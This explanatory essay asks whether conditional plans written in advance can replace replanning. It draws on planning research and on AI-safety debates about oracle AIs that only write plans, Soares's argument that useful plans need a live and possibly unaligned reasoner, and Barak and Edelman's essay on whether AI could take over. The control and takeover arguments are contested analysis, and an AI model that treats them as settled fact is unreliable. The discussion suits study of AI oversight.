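# Can a plan with built-in contingencies replace ongoing feedback?

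## What a one-shot plan is and what feedback adds

A one-shot plan is one that a person or program produces in response to a single request and does not revise. The planner sees nothing of what happens afterwards. A hospital's discharge instructions are a one-shot plan, even when they include a contingency such as coming back if the fever passes 39 degrees. A car's satellite navigator, by contrast, tracks the car's position throughout the trip and computes a new route after each wrong turn.

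AI safety researchers discuss the one-shot plan as a way to use a very capable AI without letting it act. The AI answers one request with one document, and people decide whether to carry it out. Ngo and Yudkowsky, two researchers who disagree about how dangerous advanced AI will be, discussed the idea in a written conversation in September 2021. Ngo asked Yudkowsky to suppose that a system could make much better plans than any human, but that it "just writes them down for humans to look at". Yudkowsky doubted that having people carry out the plans makes them any safer. If a superintelligence designs nanomachines, he argued, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself or a person retypes them into an email. He asked what criterion the system uses to select the plans it shows people.

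That reply concerns whether the plan is safe to follow. Whether it would work is a separate question. Nate Soares, who had moderated the 2021 conversation, raised this doubt in the comments on Raemon and Wentworth's *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue about that conversation. He argued that reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to generate a full plan in advance. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what a plan may contain, and planning research has exact terms for that.

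### Fixed plans, conditional plans and policies

The simplest plan is a fixed plan, a list of actions to take in order whatever happens along the way. Control engineers call it open-loop. A fixed plan is enough when the starting point is certain and each action has a predictable effect. *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* (Tu, Son and Baral, 2006) gives an example where it is not enough. A security robot has to make sure that a window is locked after nine in the evening. It knows that the window is shut, but not whether it is locked. Flipping the lock locks an unlocked window and unlocks a locked one, so no fixed plan works from both starting states. A robot that first checks the window, and flips the lock only if the window is unlocked, succeeds either way.

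The robot's procedure is a conditional plan: it contains a test and an instruction for each result of the test. Tu and colleagues define conditional plans recursively, which means that they build larger ones out of smaller ones:

1. The empty plan, which contains no action, is a conditional plan.
2. An ordinary action followed by a conditional plan is a conditional plan.
3. A test followed by one conditional plan for each possible result is a conditional plan.

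A one-shot plan consists only of actions and tests. If the plan begins with an action, the executor (the person or system carrying it out) performs the action and goes on to the rest. If it begins with a test, the executor performs the test and follows the branch for the result. The possible results are mutually exclusive and cover every case, so exactly one branch applies. A branch may contain further tests with their own branches, which gives the whole plan the shape of a tree.

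A fixed plan is the special case that uses only the first two rules. If a plan has a maximum length, adding loops doesn't let it do anything it couldn't do with branches alone. For example, "try the door up to three times" is shorthand for three tests, each inside a branch of the one before.

The window example also shows how a plan can depend on its writer's assumptions. The possible test results are open, locked, and shut but unlocked, so the plan needs a branch for an open window even though the robot's information rules that out. One of the plans that Tu and colleagues list does nothing in that branch, while another closes the window and then locks it. Both plans reach the goal if the robot's information is correct, but only the second does if someone has left the window open.

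A policy is broader than a conditional plan. It gives an action for each situation, or each history of observations, that it covers, including situations that would never arise if the executor followed the policy from the start. If the executor slips and ends up somewhere unexpected, the policy may therefore still have an instruction. But for a task with a limited number of steps and a known starting point, anyone can turn a policy into a conditional plan by writing down its first action, then a branch for each thing the executor might observe next, and so on to the end.

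*A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I* (Poole, 2013; first appeared in 1996) makes two further points. First, a robot can base its actions only on what it senses and remembers, not directly on what is true. So "if the bridge is open, cross it" means "if the scout reports that the bridge is open, cross it", and the scout may be wrong. Second, if later branches of a plan depend on an early observation, the executor must keep a record of that observation.

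Poole also explains how to compare plans when none is certain to succeed. In his example, a robot has to get into a laboratory whose door may be locked. The key may be in one of several places, and the robot may fall down a staircase on the way. The robot gains 1,000 points for getting in, loses 1,000 for crashing, and adds whatever remains of its initial budget of 200 to its score. The best plan is the conditional plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average score weighted by the probability of each outcome, but even that plan may fail on a given attempt.

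### Feedback to the executor and feedback to the planner

Closed-loop feedback exists whenever observations made during execution affect later actions. The window robot has it because the robot looks at the lock and acts on what it finds. This is true even if the plan's author finished work years ago, since the plan already contains the response.

Observations can also reach the planner, who then makes a new plan, as the navigator does after a wrong turn. This is called replanning, and the feedback it requires is the only kind a one-shot plan lacks. The phrase "a plan without feedback" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that the planner learns nothing after writing the plan, which is true of every one-shot plan, or that the actions ignore events, which is true only of fixed plans. An argument that fixed plans are hopeless in a changeable world doesn't apply to a plan with built-in contingencies,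 such as the hospital's instruction sheet.

Software agents built on language models can plan in either way, and *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference formally. The agents in the paper answer questions by making tool calls, which are requests to a database or a search engine. In single-step planning, the model chooses each call from the question and the calls and results so far. In full-horizon planning, it writes the whole sequence of calls from the question alone. If a call fails, the full-horizon planner can write a new sequence using the question and everything that has happened up to the failure. It then has the same information a single-step planner would have at that point, and the only difference is that a single-step planner uses such information before every call rather than only after a failure. An agent that replans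 in this way has planned more than once, so its plan is no longer one-shot.

Even in the first full-horizon sequence, later steps can depend on what earlier steps return. One of the questions is whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. The plan contains a step that looks up Instagram's parent company and a later step that looks up the number of employees of whatever company the earlier step returned. The planner doesn't need to know which company that is or write a branch for every company in the database. A conditional plan like this can be much shorter than the tree of branches it represents. A commenter on *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* observed that, for plans in general, specifying an instruction to observe something and then apply a function to the result takes far less computation than specifying a table that pairs every sequence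 of observations with an action.

### Two bridges and a ferry

A small example quantifies these differences. A relief convoy has to cross a river. Bridge A is open with probability 0.6 and bridge B with probability 0.5, independently of A. The convoy cannot tell whether a bridge is open until it gets there, but it has time to try both.

The fixed plan "take A" succeeds 60% of the time. The conditional plan "take A; if it is closed, take B" succeeds whenever A is open and in half of the remaining cases, which is 80% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8). Suppose the convoy has a radio and asks the planner for instructions at each step. The planner sends it to A and, if the convoy reports that A is closed, sends it to B. This also succeeds 80% of the time. The radio adds nothing because the planner had already worked out what to do about a closed bridge and could write it down before the convoy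 left.

Suppose there is also a ferry that the planner did not know about. It runs half the time, independently of the bridges, and the convoy learns of it from a sign near bridge B. A convoy with a radio reports the sign, and the planner directs the convoy to the landing stage whenever both bridges are closed. Both are closed 20% of the time, and the ferry is running in half of those cases, so the success rate rises to 90%. A convoy that strictly follows the written plan still succeeds only 80% of the time, because the plan has no instruction for a ferry and the convoy stops at the second closed bridge.

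| Arrangement | Who responds to observations | Two bridges | With the unknown ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan: "take A" | Nobody | 60% | 60% |
| Conditional plan: "take A; if it is closed, take B" | The convoy, by following a branch | 80% | 80% |
| Planner who receives a report at each step | The planner, by replanning | 80% | 90% |
| Convoy that replans for itself | The convoy, by replanning | 80% | 90% |

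In the last row, a convoy leader who reads the sign and understands that the goal is to cross the river can drive to the ferry without radioing anyone for instructions.

The written plan reaches 80% rather than 90% because the planner didn't know about the ferry, not because the plan was written in advance. Had the planner known about the ferry at the outset, the plan would have had one more branch ("if B is closed too, try the ferry") and would also have reached 90%.

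### When a written policy does as well as replanning

The example is a case of a general result. If two planners have the same aim, model of the world and observations, and both have unlimited computation, the best policy written in advance does exactly as well as the best replanning.

The proof is short. Call everything that the executor has done and observed so far the history, h. The model gives the probability P(o | h, a) of observing o after taking action a at that point. The value of a history, V(h), is the expected utility of continuing from it in the best way, and it satisfies

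V(h) = max over actions a of Σₒ P(o | h, a) × V(h followed by a and o)

At the end of the task, the value is the utility of what has happened, so a planner can start from all possible endings and work backwards. Someone who writes a policy in advance does this for every history and records the best action for each, while someone who replans waits to see which history occurs and does the same calculation for that one. Both calculations have the same inputs, so they give the same action or ones of equal value, and the two planners perform equally well whatever happens.

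The ferry example violates the condition about the model, because the planner who received reports learned of an option that the plan's writer had left out. The other conditions can fail too. Suppose the convoy has time to try only one bridge, and aerial photographs of both reach the planner's office after the convoy has left. With a radio, the planner can direct the convoy to an open bridge whenever there is one, which is 80% of the time. Without a radio, the convoy's best choice is to drive to A, which succeeds 60% of the time. Adding branches to the plan can't help, because the convoy never receives the observation they would depend on. The executor can also be the one with better information. A driver may notice that a road surface is giving way, while a distant planner knows only what the driver manages to report about it.

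Computation is the condition that matters most for large tasks. A plan that responds to 20 yes-or-no observations can have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, final branches. Yudkowsky made a related point in the 2021 conversation with Ngo. He thought an effective book of regulations of the form "if you observe this, do that" would need a physically unmanageable number of rules. Even an ideal replanner has to account for all the branches, because the best first move depends on the value of everything that might follow. But replanning lets a planner with limited time estimate distant possibilities roughly and think hard only about the one that comes up.

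The commenter who stated the equivalence in the debate's own terms also emphasized complexity. For every plan to "build a powerful reasoner and hand it the problem", there should be another, perhaps very complicated, that lists the steps the reasoner would have taken. On this view, the hard problems may be exactly those for which the second plan is far more complicated than the first.

This result applies to the best possible replanning, and a cruder kind can do worse than a written plan. Suppose again that the convoy has time for only one bridge. It can send a scout to check both first, but the delay cuts its chance of getting across by a twentieth. A planner that compares only fixed plans will never send the scout, however often it replans, because "take A" succeeds 60% of the time and "send the scout, then take A" only 57%. The conditional plan "send the scout, then take a bridge that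 is open" succeeds 76% of the time (0.95 × 0.8). To recognize this benefit, a planner must consider in advance how the scout's report will affect which bridge the convoy takes.

These conditions fail to some extent in any large real-world task, and the dispute over one-shot plans is about what happens then. Soares argues that the planner has to see what happens, because a single request for a hard real-world plan will return nothing, run out of resources, produce a plan that calls for a live reasoner, or turn into a consultation at every step (the four-outcome argument). Others hold that a plan of usable length can cover most of what matters with branches, thresholds and review procedures written in advance. A third position leaves the replanning to the people who carry out the plan, who are there to read the sign for the ferry and can change the route while keeping the aim.

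## The case that a planner must see what happens

Soares gives the fullest version of this argument in his comment on the Raemon and Wentworth dialogue. He describes a biologist who runs an experiment and uses the result to choose the next one. To replace the biologist with a plan written in advance, someone would have to specify the first experiment, a follow-up for each possible result, a follow-up for each result of those, and so on. Soares argues that this tree-shaped conditional plan quickly becomes too large to write.

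Suppose the project takes 20 experiments, each with three possible results. The biologist will see only 20 results, but they could come in any of 3²⁰, or 3,486,784,401, possible sequences. A plan that listed every sequence, at 50 to a page, would run to about 70 million pages, and one more experiment would triple its length.

Soares adds that even with unlimited paper, someone would still have to work out what belongs on each page. Making sense of a surprising result takes effort, and sometimes the biologist has to rethink the concepts behind the whole project. The biologist does this only for results that occur, while the plan's author has to do it for every result that might occur, including any that would point to different laws of physics. The tree above contains about 5.2 billion results across all its stages. If each took a week to interpret, the biologist would spend 20 weeks and the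 plan's author about 100 million years.

"Reasoners are a way of compressing plans," Soares writes. An instruction to do some science and digest the actual results can replace the whole tree of contingencies if whoever receives it can reason. He compares this to chess, where nobody can write out in advance a move for every sequence of replies, so a chess program has to run again after each of the opponent's moves. Planning a single line of play doesn't help much either. Another commenter calculated that if the opponent makes the expected reply 98% of the time, a line of 40 moves goes as planned only about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰).

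### Four ways a request for a plan can end

Soares applies this reasoning to an oracle, an AI that answers questions and takes no other action. If people ask it for a plan to do something hard in the real world, he argues, the request can end in only four ways:

1. The oracle reports that it found no plan.
2. The oracle runs out of memory or time.
3. The oracle returns a plan that involves running a reasoner while the plan is under way.
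4. The oracle asks for observations as they come in and returns one action at a time, usually without people being able to tell what the action is for.

An oracle that finds nothing or runs out of resources is useless. If the plan depends on a live reasoner, people have to make sure that the reasoner is aligned, meaning that it pursues what they want it to. They hoped to avoid that problem by asking only for a plan. If the oracle chooses every action as events unfold, it is itself the live reasoner, and Soares thinks that calling it an "oracle" then only gives people false comfort.

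He also doubts that the oracle could avoid this problem by including a blueprint for a trustworthy reasoner in the plan. Specifying a working mind is hard, and specifying one whose goals people can identify from its design is harder. Anyone who expects such a blueprint has to explain how the oracle solved problems that human researchers find difficult, and why people should believe that it solved them correctly. Soares expects the first good enough reasoner to come from a more active system that has learned by working through many environments. People may not be able to identify such a system's goals or separate them from the rest of its mind.

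Soares limits his claim to what AI safety researchers call pivotal acts, actions large enough to protect humanity from the dangers of advanced AI. He knows of none that looks easy enough to do without a live reasoner. He accepts that other ambitious tasks may avoid these endings. For example, an enormous amount of fast trial and error might cure cancer. A plan to test a million compounds and keep those that kill tumour cells and spare healthy ones takes only a few lines, because the executor handles every result the same way.

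The line between these tasks and easier ones is unclear. A commenter raised this problem for the dialogue's argument that most plans for curing cancer work through agents that seek power. The same argument could be made about winning a chess game, founding a billion-dollar company or taking over the galaxy, yet it plainly fails for chess. Someone answered that the danger depends on how difficult a task is and how isolated it is from the rest of the world. That seems right but incomplete. The commenter replied that it doesn't explain why the danger should begin at one level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Soares's argument about oracles has the same gap, since it applies only to tasks that are hard enough.

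The four endings also leave out some intermediate cases. A plan might have a catch-all branch that tells the executor to stop and ask the planner again whenever something unforeseen happens. How much control this gives people depends on how often it happens. They can study each answer for months if it happens twice in ten years, but can do little except obey if it happens every few minutes. The live reasoner that a plan calls for could also be the people carrying it out rather than a machine.

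The four-outcome argument therefore depends on its premise that no ordinary conditional plan of usable length will work. That might be true for three separate reasons. The plan may be too large to write, even if each part of it is easy. Anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers, but a table of all such products would have nearly 10²⁰ entries. The plan may be short but take too long to find, like the combination to a safe. Or its success may depend on events that nobody can predict, in which case neither a longer plan nor more computing helps.

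### Plans too large to write down

Robotics researchers argued about the size of plans in the 1980s. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), Schoppers proposed a robot that would be ready for anything, including sabotage. Planning programs at the time usually started from a known situation and worked out a sequence of actions to reach the goal. Schoppers gave his planner only the goal. Since it couldn't assume any particular course of events, it had to specify a reaction to each anticipated situation. He called the result a universal plan, which is a kind of policy.

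Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), objected that such a plan would be impossibly large. He set aside how hard it would be to work out the right reactions and considered only the space needed to store them. In his argument, a robot has n sensors, each either on or off, and every combination of readings can occur, which gives 2ⁿ situations. Even if the robot only has to decide whether or not to act, a universal plan must assign a yes or a no to each situation, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible plans. With three sensors there are eight situations and 256 plans. With five sensors there are 32 situations and more than four billion plans.

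The robot doesn't have to store its plan as a table. It could use an electronic circuit that computes the answer from the sensor readings, and a circuit can be much smaller than the table it replaces. Ginsberg therefore counted circuits too. A circuit consists of gates, each of which turns two on-or-off inputs into one output, and there are 16 possible types of gate. A circuit with g gates has 2g gate inputs and one final output to connect, and each connection can come from any of the g gates or n sensors. So there are at most 16ᵍ × (g + n)^(2g + 1) circuits of that size. Each circuit carries out only one plan, so there can be a circuit for every plan only if

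16ᵍ × (g + n)^(2g + 1) ≥ 2^(2ⁿ)

Ginsberg concluded that a typical universal plan for n sensors needs on the order of 2ⁿ gates. Solving the inequality gives a somewhat smaller number that still grows exponentially. A typical plan needs at least about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors, which is practical, but at least 15 billion for 40.

The argument's weak point is that its count applies to a "typical" plan, meaning one picked at random from all possible plans. A useful plan isn't random, and it may treat millions of situations alike and so fit into a small circuit. Ginsberg anticipated this reply and agreed that a plan could be tiny if the robot had a sensor that reported, in effect, "take action 1 now", but he doubted that real problems come with such convenient sensors. His example was a robot that has to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be arranged in more than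 9!, or 362,880, ways. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had written a universal plan for the task, but only by inventing special sensors, one of which reported how much of the word was already in place.

Chapman's *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989), in the same issue of *AI Magazine*, weakened the example by describing Blockhead, a program that solves the fruitcake problem efficiently. Chapman denied that such programs follow universal plans, so Blockhead doesn't directly vindicate Schoppers, but it shows that the number of situations a robot may face doesn't reliably indicate how much machinery it needs to deal with them.

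*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) presents the disagreement as a trade-off between time and memory. A cache is a store of answers worked out earlier. A robot that stores reactions responds faster on average but needs more memory, while one that stores nothing has to compute every response when it is needed. Schoppers thought that storing everything and storing nothing were both undesirable, and argued for storing more than Ginsberg would. He also proposed storing one reaction for a whole class of situations. If the problem has enough structure, a plan can then need fewer reactions than Ginsberg counted.

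Ginsberg had already written that he would not try to argue against planning for "all the reasonably likely contingencies", or even for the vaguely likely ones. He claimed instead that no robot can store a response to every situation. When something sufficiently unlikely happens, he argued, either the robot replans or its designers' earlier decisions limit what it can do. In his rejoinder, *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), he separated plans that specify an action for all situations from plans that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. He thought both sides accepted this distinction.

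How much a plan can leave out depends on how predictable the task is. Suppose each of the 20 experiments has one expected result with a probability of 90% and two surprising results with a probability of 5% each. The 9,921 histories with three surprises or fewer have a combined probability of about 87%, although they make up fewer than three in a million of all the histories. A plan with that many final branches is long, but someone could write it. If the three results of each experiment are equally likely, every history has the same probability, and a plan would need to include about three billion of them to cover 87% of what might happen.

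Ginsberg's strongest example of the remaining cases builds on one from Schoppers, who had imagined a baby wandering through the robot's workspace and moving the blocks. Ginsberg asked what a person would do if the baby kept taking the first block away while they fetched the second. After a few rounds, the person might carry both blocks at once, put the second block down first, or lock the baby in the bathroom. The choice depends on details that hardly anyone would list in advance, such as whose baby it is. A universal plan that only tells the robot to put the block back has an instruction for this situation, but not a very good one.

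Nilsson's solution was to let a plan include "plan" as an action, so the robot could stop and plan when it had no stored response. Ginsberg agreed that this avoids the problem, but pointed out that the stored plan is then only a compact record of earlier planning, and someone still has to build the planner it calls on. Soares makes much the same point about an oracle whose plan calls for a live reasoner.

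Ginsberg himself noticed a puzzle about the count. A computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates, so if a typical universal plan needs an exponential number of gates, the count seems to show that no computer could plan, whether in advance or on the spot. Ginsberg answered that people do solve planning problems by figuring out what to do, and that it is reasonable to hope a machine could do the same as long as the world is somewhat predictable. But this means that the task has enough structure for a planner of reasonable size to handle it, and that planner is itself a compact policy for the task. Counting alone therefore can't show that a written plan has to be huge. It also leaves open whether rules much simpler than a general reasoner would work, and Soares later agreed that plans for chess could plausibly be compressed to some extent without a full reasoner.

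### Plans too costly to find

Even a short plan may be very hard to find. Computer scientists measure this kind of difficulty by how much time or memory a computer needs in the worst case as problems get larger. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, completed the picture for a basic form of planning. A problem in this form consists of a number of true-or-false facts about the world, the actions available, a goal and a description of the possible starting points. The question is whether there is any plan that is certain to reach the goal. The answer depends on how much the executor can observe along the way:

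| What the executor can observe | Each action has a single predictable effect | Actions can have several possible effects |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | PSPACE | EXP |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Some things | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

Each entry is a class of problems, and deciding whether a plan exists is among the hardest problems in that class. PSPACE problems take memory that grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. EXP problems take up to exponential time, and EXPSPACE problems up to exponential memory. 2-EXP problems can take time that grows as an exponential of an exponential.

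Uncertainty about the current situation and branching both make planning harder as one moves through the table. With n true-or-false facts, there are 2ⁿ possible states. If the executor can't tell which one is real, the planner has to track the set of states that are still possible, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) such sets. Branching adds difficulty because a plan that is certain to succeed needs a good continuation for every effect an action might have. An executor who sees everything is never uncertain about the current situation, while one who sees nothing follows a fixed plan because there are no observations to branch on. Most real projects face both difficulties, because the executor sees only some things and actions have unpredictable effects.

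Suppose that the executor can observe nothing and people would settle for a plan with, say, a 90% chance of success. Rintanen notes that no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a plan exists, because a longer plan might always do a little better and there is no general limit on how long it might have to be. Setting a maximum length makes it possible to decide.

These results support Soares's claim that working out every branch in advance can be infeasible, but they are about the hardest problems that can be stated in this form. Rintanen's proof constructs planning problems that imitate a computer with an exponentially long memory. Each problem describes only one cell of that memory, and the executor doesn't know which one, so a plan that is certain to succeed must be right about every cell. A hospital writing discharge instructions doesn't face anything like this. Its instructions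 only need to work for nearly all patients, and we can't infer much about how hard it is to find a good plan from the complexity of finding a perfect one.

The results also don't compare planning in advance with replanning. A planner who receives reports at every step but insists on the same certainty of success must know before the first action that some successful plan exists, which is the same problem and takes as much computation. Replanning takes less computation only if the planner gives up that guarantee and handles problems as they arise. This works well for laboratory experiments, where a failed attempt usually wastes only some time and materials, but poorly when an early mistake can't be undone. In those cases, even a planner with perfect reports has to think far ahead.

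### Futures that nobody can predict

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay on whether AI systems could seize control from people, Barak and Edelman argue that beyond a certain point more computing brings little benefit. They think many large real-world systems are chaotic, in the loose sense that small differences at the start grow until nobody can predict the outcome. This makes elaborate strategies built on "complex branching trees of moves and counter-moves" much less useful in the real world than in chess.

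Their main example is weather forecasting, where sophisticated models easily beat simple rules over a few days but lose their advantage further ahead because their errors grow. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown about a thousandfold, it is useful for ten days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends this to 20 days, and each further ten days requires another thousandfold improvement. But someone who takes a new measurement every morning never has to rely on a forecast more than a day old.

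Barak and Edelman apply the same idea to people. They cite data from Swedish army entrance examinations in which the heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 on a cognitive test and doctors averaged 7.4. They take this as a sign that long-range decisions reward information processing less than medium-range ones do. They conclude that an AI would be more valuable as an engineer than as a chief executive, and that people assisted by AI systems with short-term goals could compete successfully with an AI with long-term plans. They present these claims as more likely true than false.

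The Swedish data are weak evidence. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) offers another explanation: if running a company also takes a trait such as charisma, and few people have both charisma and high test scores, companies will accept somewhat lower scores to get a charismatic leader. A commenter on the essay pointed to research on the same Swedish data that found higher cognitive ability among the heads of larger companies and among those who earn more, although the effect was modest. AI Impacts accepts that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence but sees no reason to think the benefit falls to nearly zero. Finding good rules of thumb for an unpredictable system is itself difficult.

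Another commenter thought that the essay misapplied chaos theory. The theory's central results describe systems that stay within fixed bounds and settle into a stable pattern of variation, which eventually erases all trace of the starting point. Wealth and technology have instead grown for a long time without settling down, so an advantage gained now may still matter decades later, even if nobody can predict the events in between. A defender of the essay argued that complicated rules are more sensitive to noise than simple ones, so over long periods the simple part of a strategy accounts for most of its accuracy. A critic replied that the world contains processes on many timescales that influence one another, so a planner can start with the slow ones and work backwards to what has to happen sooner.

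Barak and Edelman's argument and Soares's both count against elaborate plans written in advance, but the two are in tension. Soares thinks a live reasoner would be dangerous because it could do what a written plan can't. If Barak and Edelman are right, a live reasoner can't see far ahead either, and its advantage comes from correcting its course often. AI Impacts gives the example of weather, which people can influence to some extent by seeding clouds but could control only by adjusting what they do every day as new uncertainties grow. That is a strong argument for closed-loop feedback, but if a written rule can turn each morning's measurements into that day's instructions, the planner doesn't need to see them.

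A planner can also choose a course of action that depends less on prediction. AI Impacts uses pinball to illustrate the limits of skill, because no player, however intelligent, can predict where the ball will go after more than a few bounces. A better player can react faster, which takes live feedback, but can also aim the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. Someone making a one-shot plan can similarly choose a route to the goal on which fewer unpredictable events matter.

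## The case that rules written in advance can do most of the work

A plan can respond to billions of possible histories without listing them. The biologist in Soares's example could see any of about 3.5 billion sequences of results over 20 experiments, but many of those sequences may require the same next step. The planner only has to write down the differences that change what the executor should do. The plan can give the same instruction for similar histories, repeat a step until a test passes, or compute the action from a measurement.

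### Three ways to shorten a plan

Suppose a rural clinic orders vaccine once a week for 20 weeks. Its refrigerator holds at most 49 boxes, and demand each week is low, normal or high. There are 3²⁰ possible histories of demand, so a plan with a separate order for each would again have billions of entries. But if each week's demand is independent of earlier demand, the right order depends only on which week it is and how many boxes are left. A clinic with 12 boxes in week seven, for example, should order the same amount whatever happened in the first six weeks. Since the stock can be anything from 0 to 49 boxes, the plan needs 50 entries for each of the 20 weeks, or 1,000 in total.

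Grouping histories also makes the plan easier to find. Whoever writes Soares's plan has to interpret every result that might occur, while the clinic's planner can work backwards from the last week through only 1,000 situations.

The shortcut works only if the planner has identified everything that affects the future. If high demand is a sign of an outbreak, the clinic should order more after a busy week than after a quiet one, even with the same stock. Adding last week's demand to the table makes it up to three times as long, which is still manageable. A table is much harder to make for a project in which a surprising result may change which facts matter, as Soares thinks happens in science.

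Loops shorten a plan in a different way. Suppose the clinic has to purify its water, and each treatment makes the water safe 30% of the time, independently of earlier attempts. A plan that allows for three treatments succeeds about 66% of the time. The instruction "treat the water and test it until it passes" is shorter, and it succeeds within 20 rounds more than 99.9% of the time. If the equipment is broken, the loop never ends, so a careful planner sets a maximum number of rounds and says what to do if the water still fails.

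Rintanen (1999), in *Constructing Conditional Plans by a Theorem-Prover*, describes a general form for plans with built-in contingencies. The plan has a small number of internal states, each with its own action, and each observation determines which state comes next. A sequence of observations can lead back to an earlier state, forming a loop, so a plan with ten states can guide a project of any length.

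But a short plan may still be hard to check. Rintanen points out that confirming that a conditional plan always works may require considering an exponential number of circumstances. With 30 uncertain yes-or-no facts, there are more than a billion starting situations. People who can read a plan in five minutes may therefore have no practical way to tell whether it works in all of them.

A plan is most compact when written as a decision rule. The clinic could replace its 1,000 entries with "order enough to bring the stock up to 40 boxes". It would then order 28 boxes if it had 12, and 9 if it had 31. If the best target changes from week to week, the plan needs 20 weekly targets. The rule still works if the clinic buys a bigger refrigerator, a case the table doesn't cover.

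A rule can also be too simple. If the supplier charges a large fee for each delivery, topping up every week wastes money. The clinic would do better with a two-number rule, such as "if the stock is below 15, order enough to bring it up to 40". Someone has to realize that the fee requires a different kind of rule, and that can take more thought than filling in a table.

### The best plan with a limited number of branches

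Sometimes a plan has to stay short even though a longer one would do better. Meuleau and Smith (2003), in *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning*, give the example of daily plans for a Mars rover. Nobody knows exactly how much time and energy the rover's tasks will take, so its plan needs contingencies. But the plan also has to be simple enough for scientists and mission staff to understand and change. They have limited time to simulate it in detail, and the rover has limited storage and a slow connection to Earth. People who want to review an AI-written plan before carrying it out would likewise need to be able to understand and change it.

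Meuleau and Smith define the best *k*-contingency plan as the one with the highest expected total reward among all plans with at most *k* branch points, or tests. If *k* is zero, this is the best fixed plan, and if there is no limit, it is the best policy. The limit can apply to the whole plan or to each path through it. A plan limited to three two-way tests on each path can contain seven tests in total (1 + 2 + 4). In a third version, all the tests lie on one path, so the plan has a main line with branches that contain no further tests.

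None of these plans contains loops, which NASA doesn't allow for the rover. The rover's resources only run down, so it is never in exactly the same situation twice, and what it should do depends on how much of them is left.

To find the best plan, the planner has to account for stretches in which the executor acts without looking. An action chosen for such a stretch has to be good on average over all the situations that the executor might be in. Meuleau and Smith therefore calculate with a belief state, x, which gives the probability of each situation. They also keep track of how many tests the plan has left. Let V(x, k, t) be the expected reward of the best continuation with k tests and t steps remaining, and let R(x, a) be the expected immediate reward of action a. Leaving out the discounting of later rewards, V(x, k, t) is the larger of these two values:

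- **Act without looking:** max over actions a of [R(x, a) + V(x after a, k, t − 1)]
- **Use a test:** Σₒ P(o | x) × V(x updated on o, k − 1, t)

When no tests remain, only the first option is available, and when no steps remain, the value is zero. The computer solves the problem for zero tests, uses those values to solve it for one test, and continues up to *k*. A calculation for three tests therefore also gives the value of the best plan with two, one or zero tests, so people can see what each additional test is worth before deciding how long a plan to accept.

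Meuleau and Smith argue that finding the best short plan with contingencies may be harder than finding either the best fixed plan or the best policy. There are far fewer fixed plans to search, and the usual shortcuts for finding a policy don't work when the plan can include only a limited number of tests. Requiring the planner to split readings at a threshold reduces the number of options. If an instrument has ten possible readings and the planner may divide them between two branches in any way, Meuleau and Smith's formula gives 1,022 options. If one branch must take all the readings up to a threshold and the other the rest, there are only nine.

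They tried their method on a standard puzzle in which a player faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it. Opening the safe door gains 6 points and opening the tiger's door loses 10. The player can also pay 1 point to listen, which indicates the correct door 85% of the time. After the player opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and a new round begins. These figures determine how much each test is worth:

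| Number of steps | Fixed plan | One test on each path | Two tests on each path |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | −2.00 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 3 | −3.00 | 1.60 | 1.86 |
| 4 | −4.00 | 0.60 | 5.20 |

The best fixed plan is to keep listening and never open a door, because listening loses 1 point and opening a random door loses 2 on average. With two steps and one test, the player can listen and then open the door that seems safe, which scores an average of 2.6 points (−1 + 0.85 × 6 − 0.15 × 10), 4.6 more than listening twice. With three steps, a second test lets the player listen again before choosing, which adds only about a quarter of a point. With four steps, the player has time for two rounds, so the second test informs a separate decision and adds another 4.6 points.

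An extra branch adds little when it double-checks an earlier result but a lot when it covers a new decision, so the gain from adding branches doesn't always shrink. A long project with many separate decisions may need a test for each, although a loop could cover them all if the decisions are alike, as they are here.

On the tiger puzzle and a maze with 11 positions, Meuleau and Smith's method was faster than a program that tried every possible plan. It was slower on a 10-by-10 grid, where the player could reach only a few positions in the time available. These problems are tiny, and nobody could do the exact calculation for something like a research programme, so a planner would have to guess which few tests matter most.

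### When a few branches are enough

How well such a guess can work depends on how a project's risks are distributed. Suppose a project fails 38% of the time under a fixed plan, at most one thing can go wrong on each attempt, and each branch completely repairs one cause of failure. In the first version, five causes have probabilities of 20%, 10%, 5%, 2% and 1%. In the second, 38 causes have a probability of 1% each. The planner covers the most likely causes first.

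| Branches | Five unequal causes | 38 equal causes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 62% | 62% |
| 1 | 82% | 63% |
| 2 | 92% | 64% |
| 3 | 97% | 65% |
| 4 | 99% | 66% |
| 5 | 100% | 67% |

Both projects start with the same chance of success, but raising it to 95% takes three branches in one and 33 in the other. A planner who knows only that a project has a 38% chance of failure can't tell how much a short conditional plan would help.

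Causes with the same remedy need only one branch. If the 38 causes are faults in 38 parts of a machine, and the crew has a spare machine, "if the machine stops, use the spare" covers all of them. The crew doesn't need to know which part failed. The plan needs only one branch for each different response, and there can be far fewer responses than things that might go wrong.

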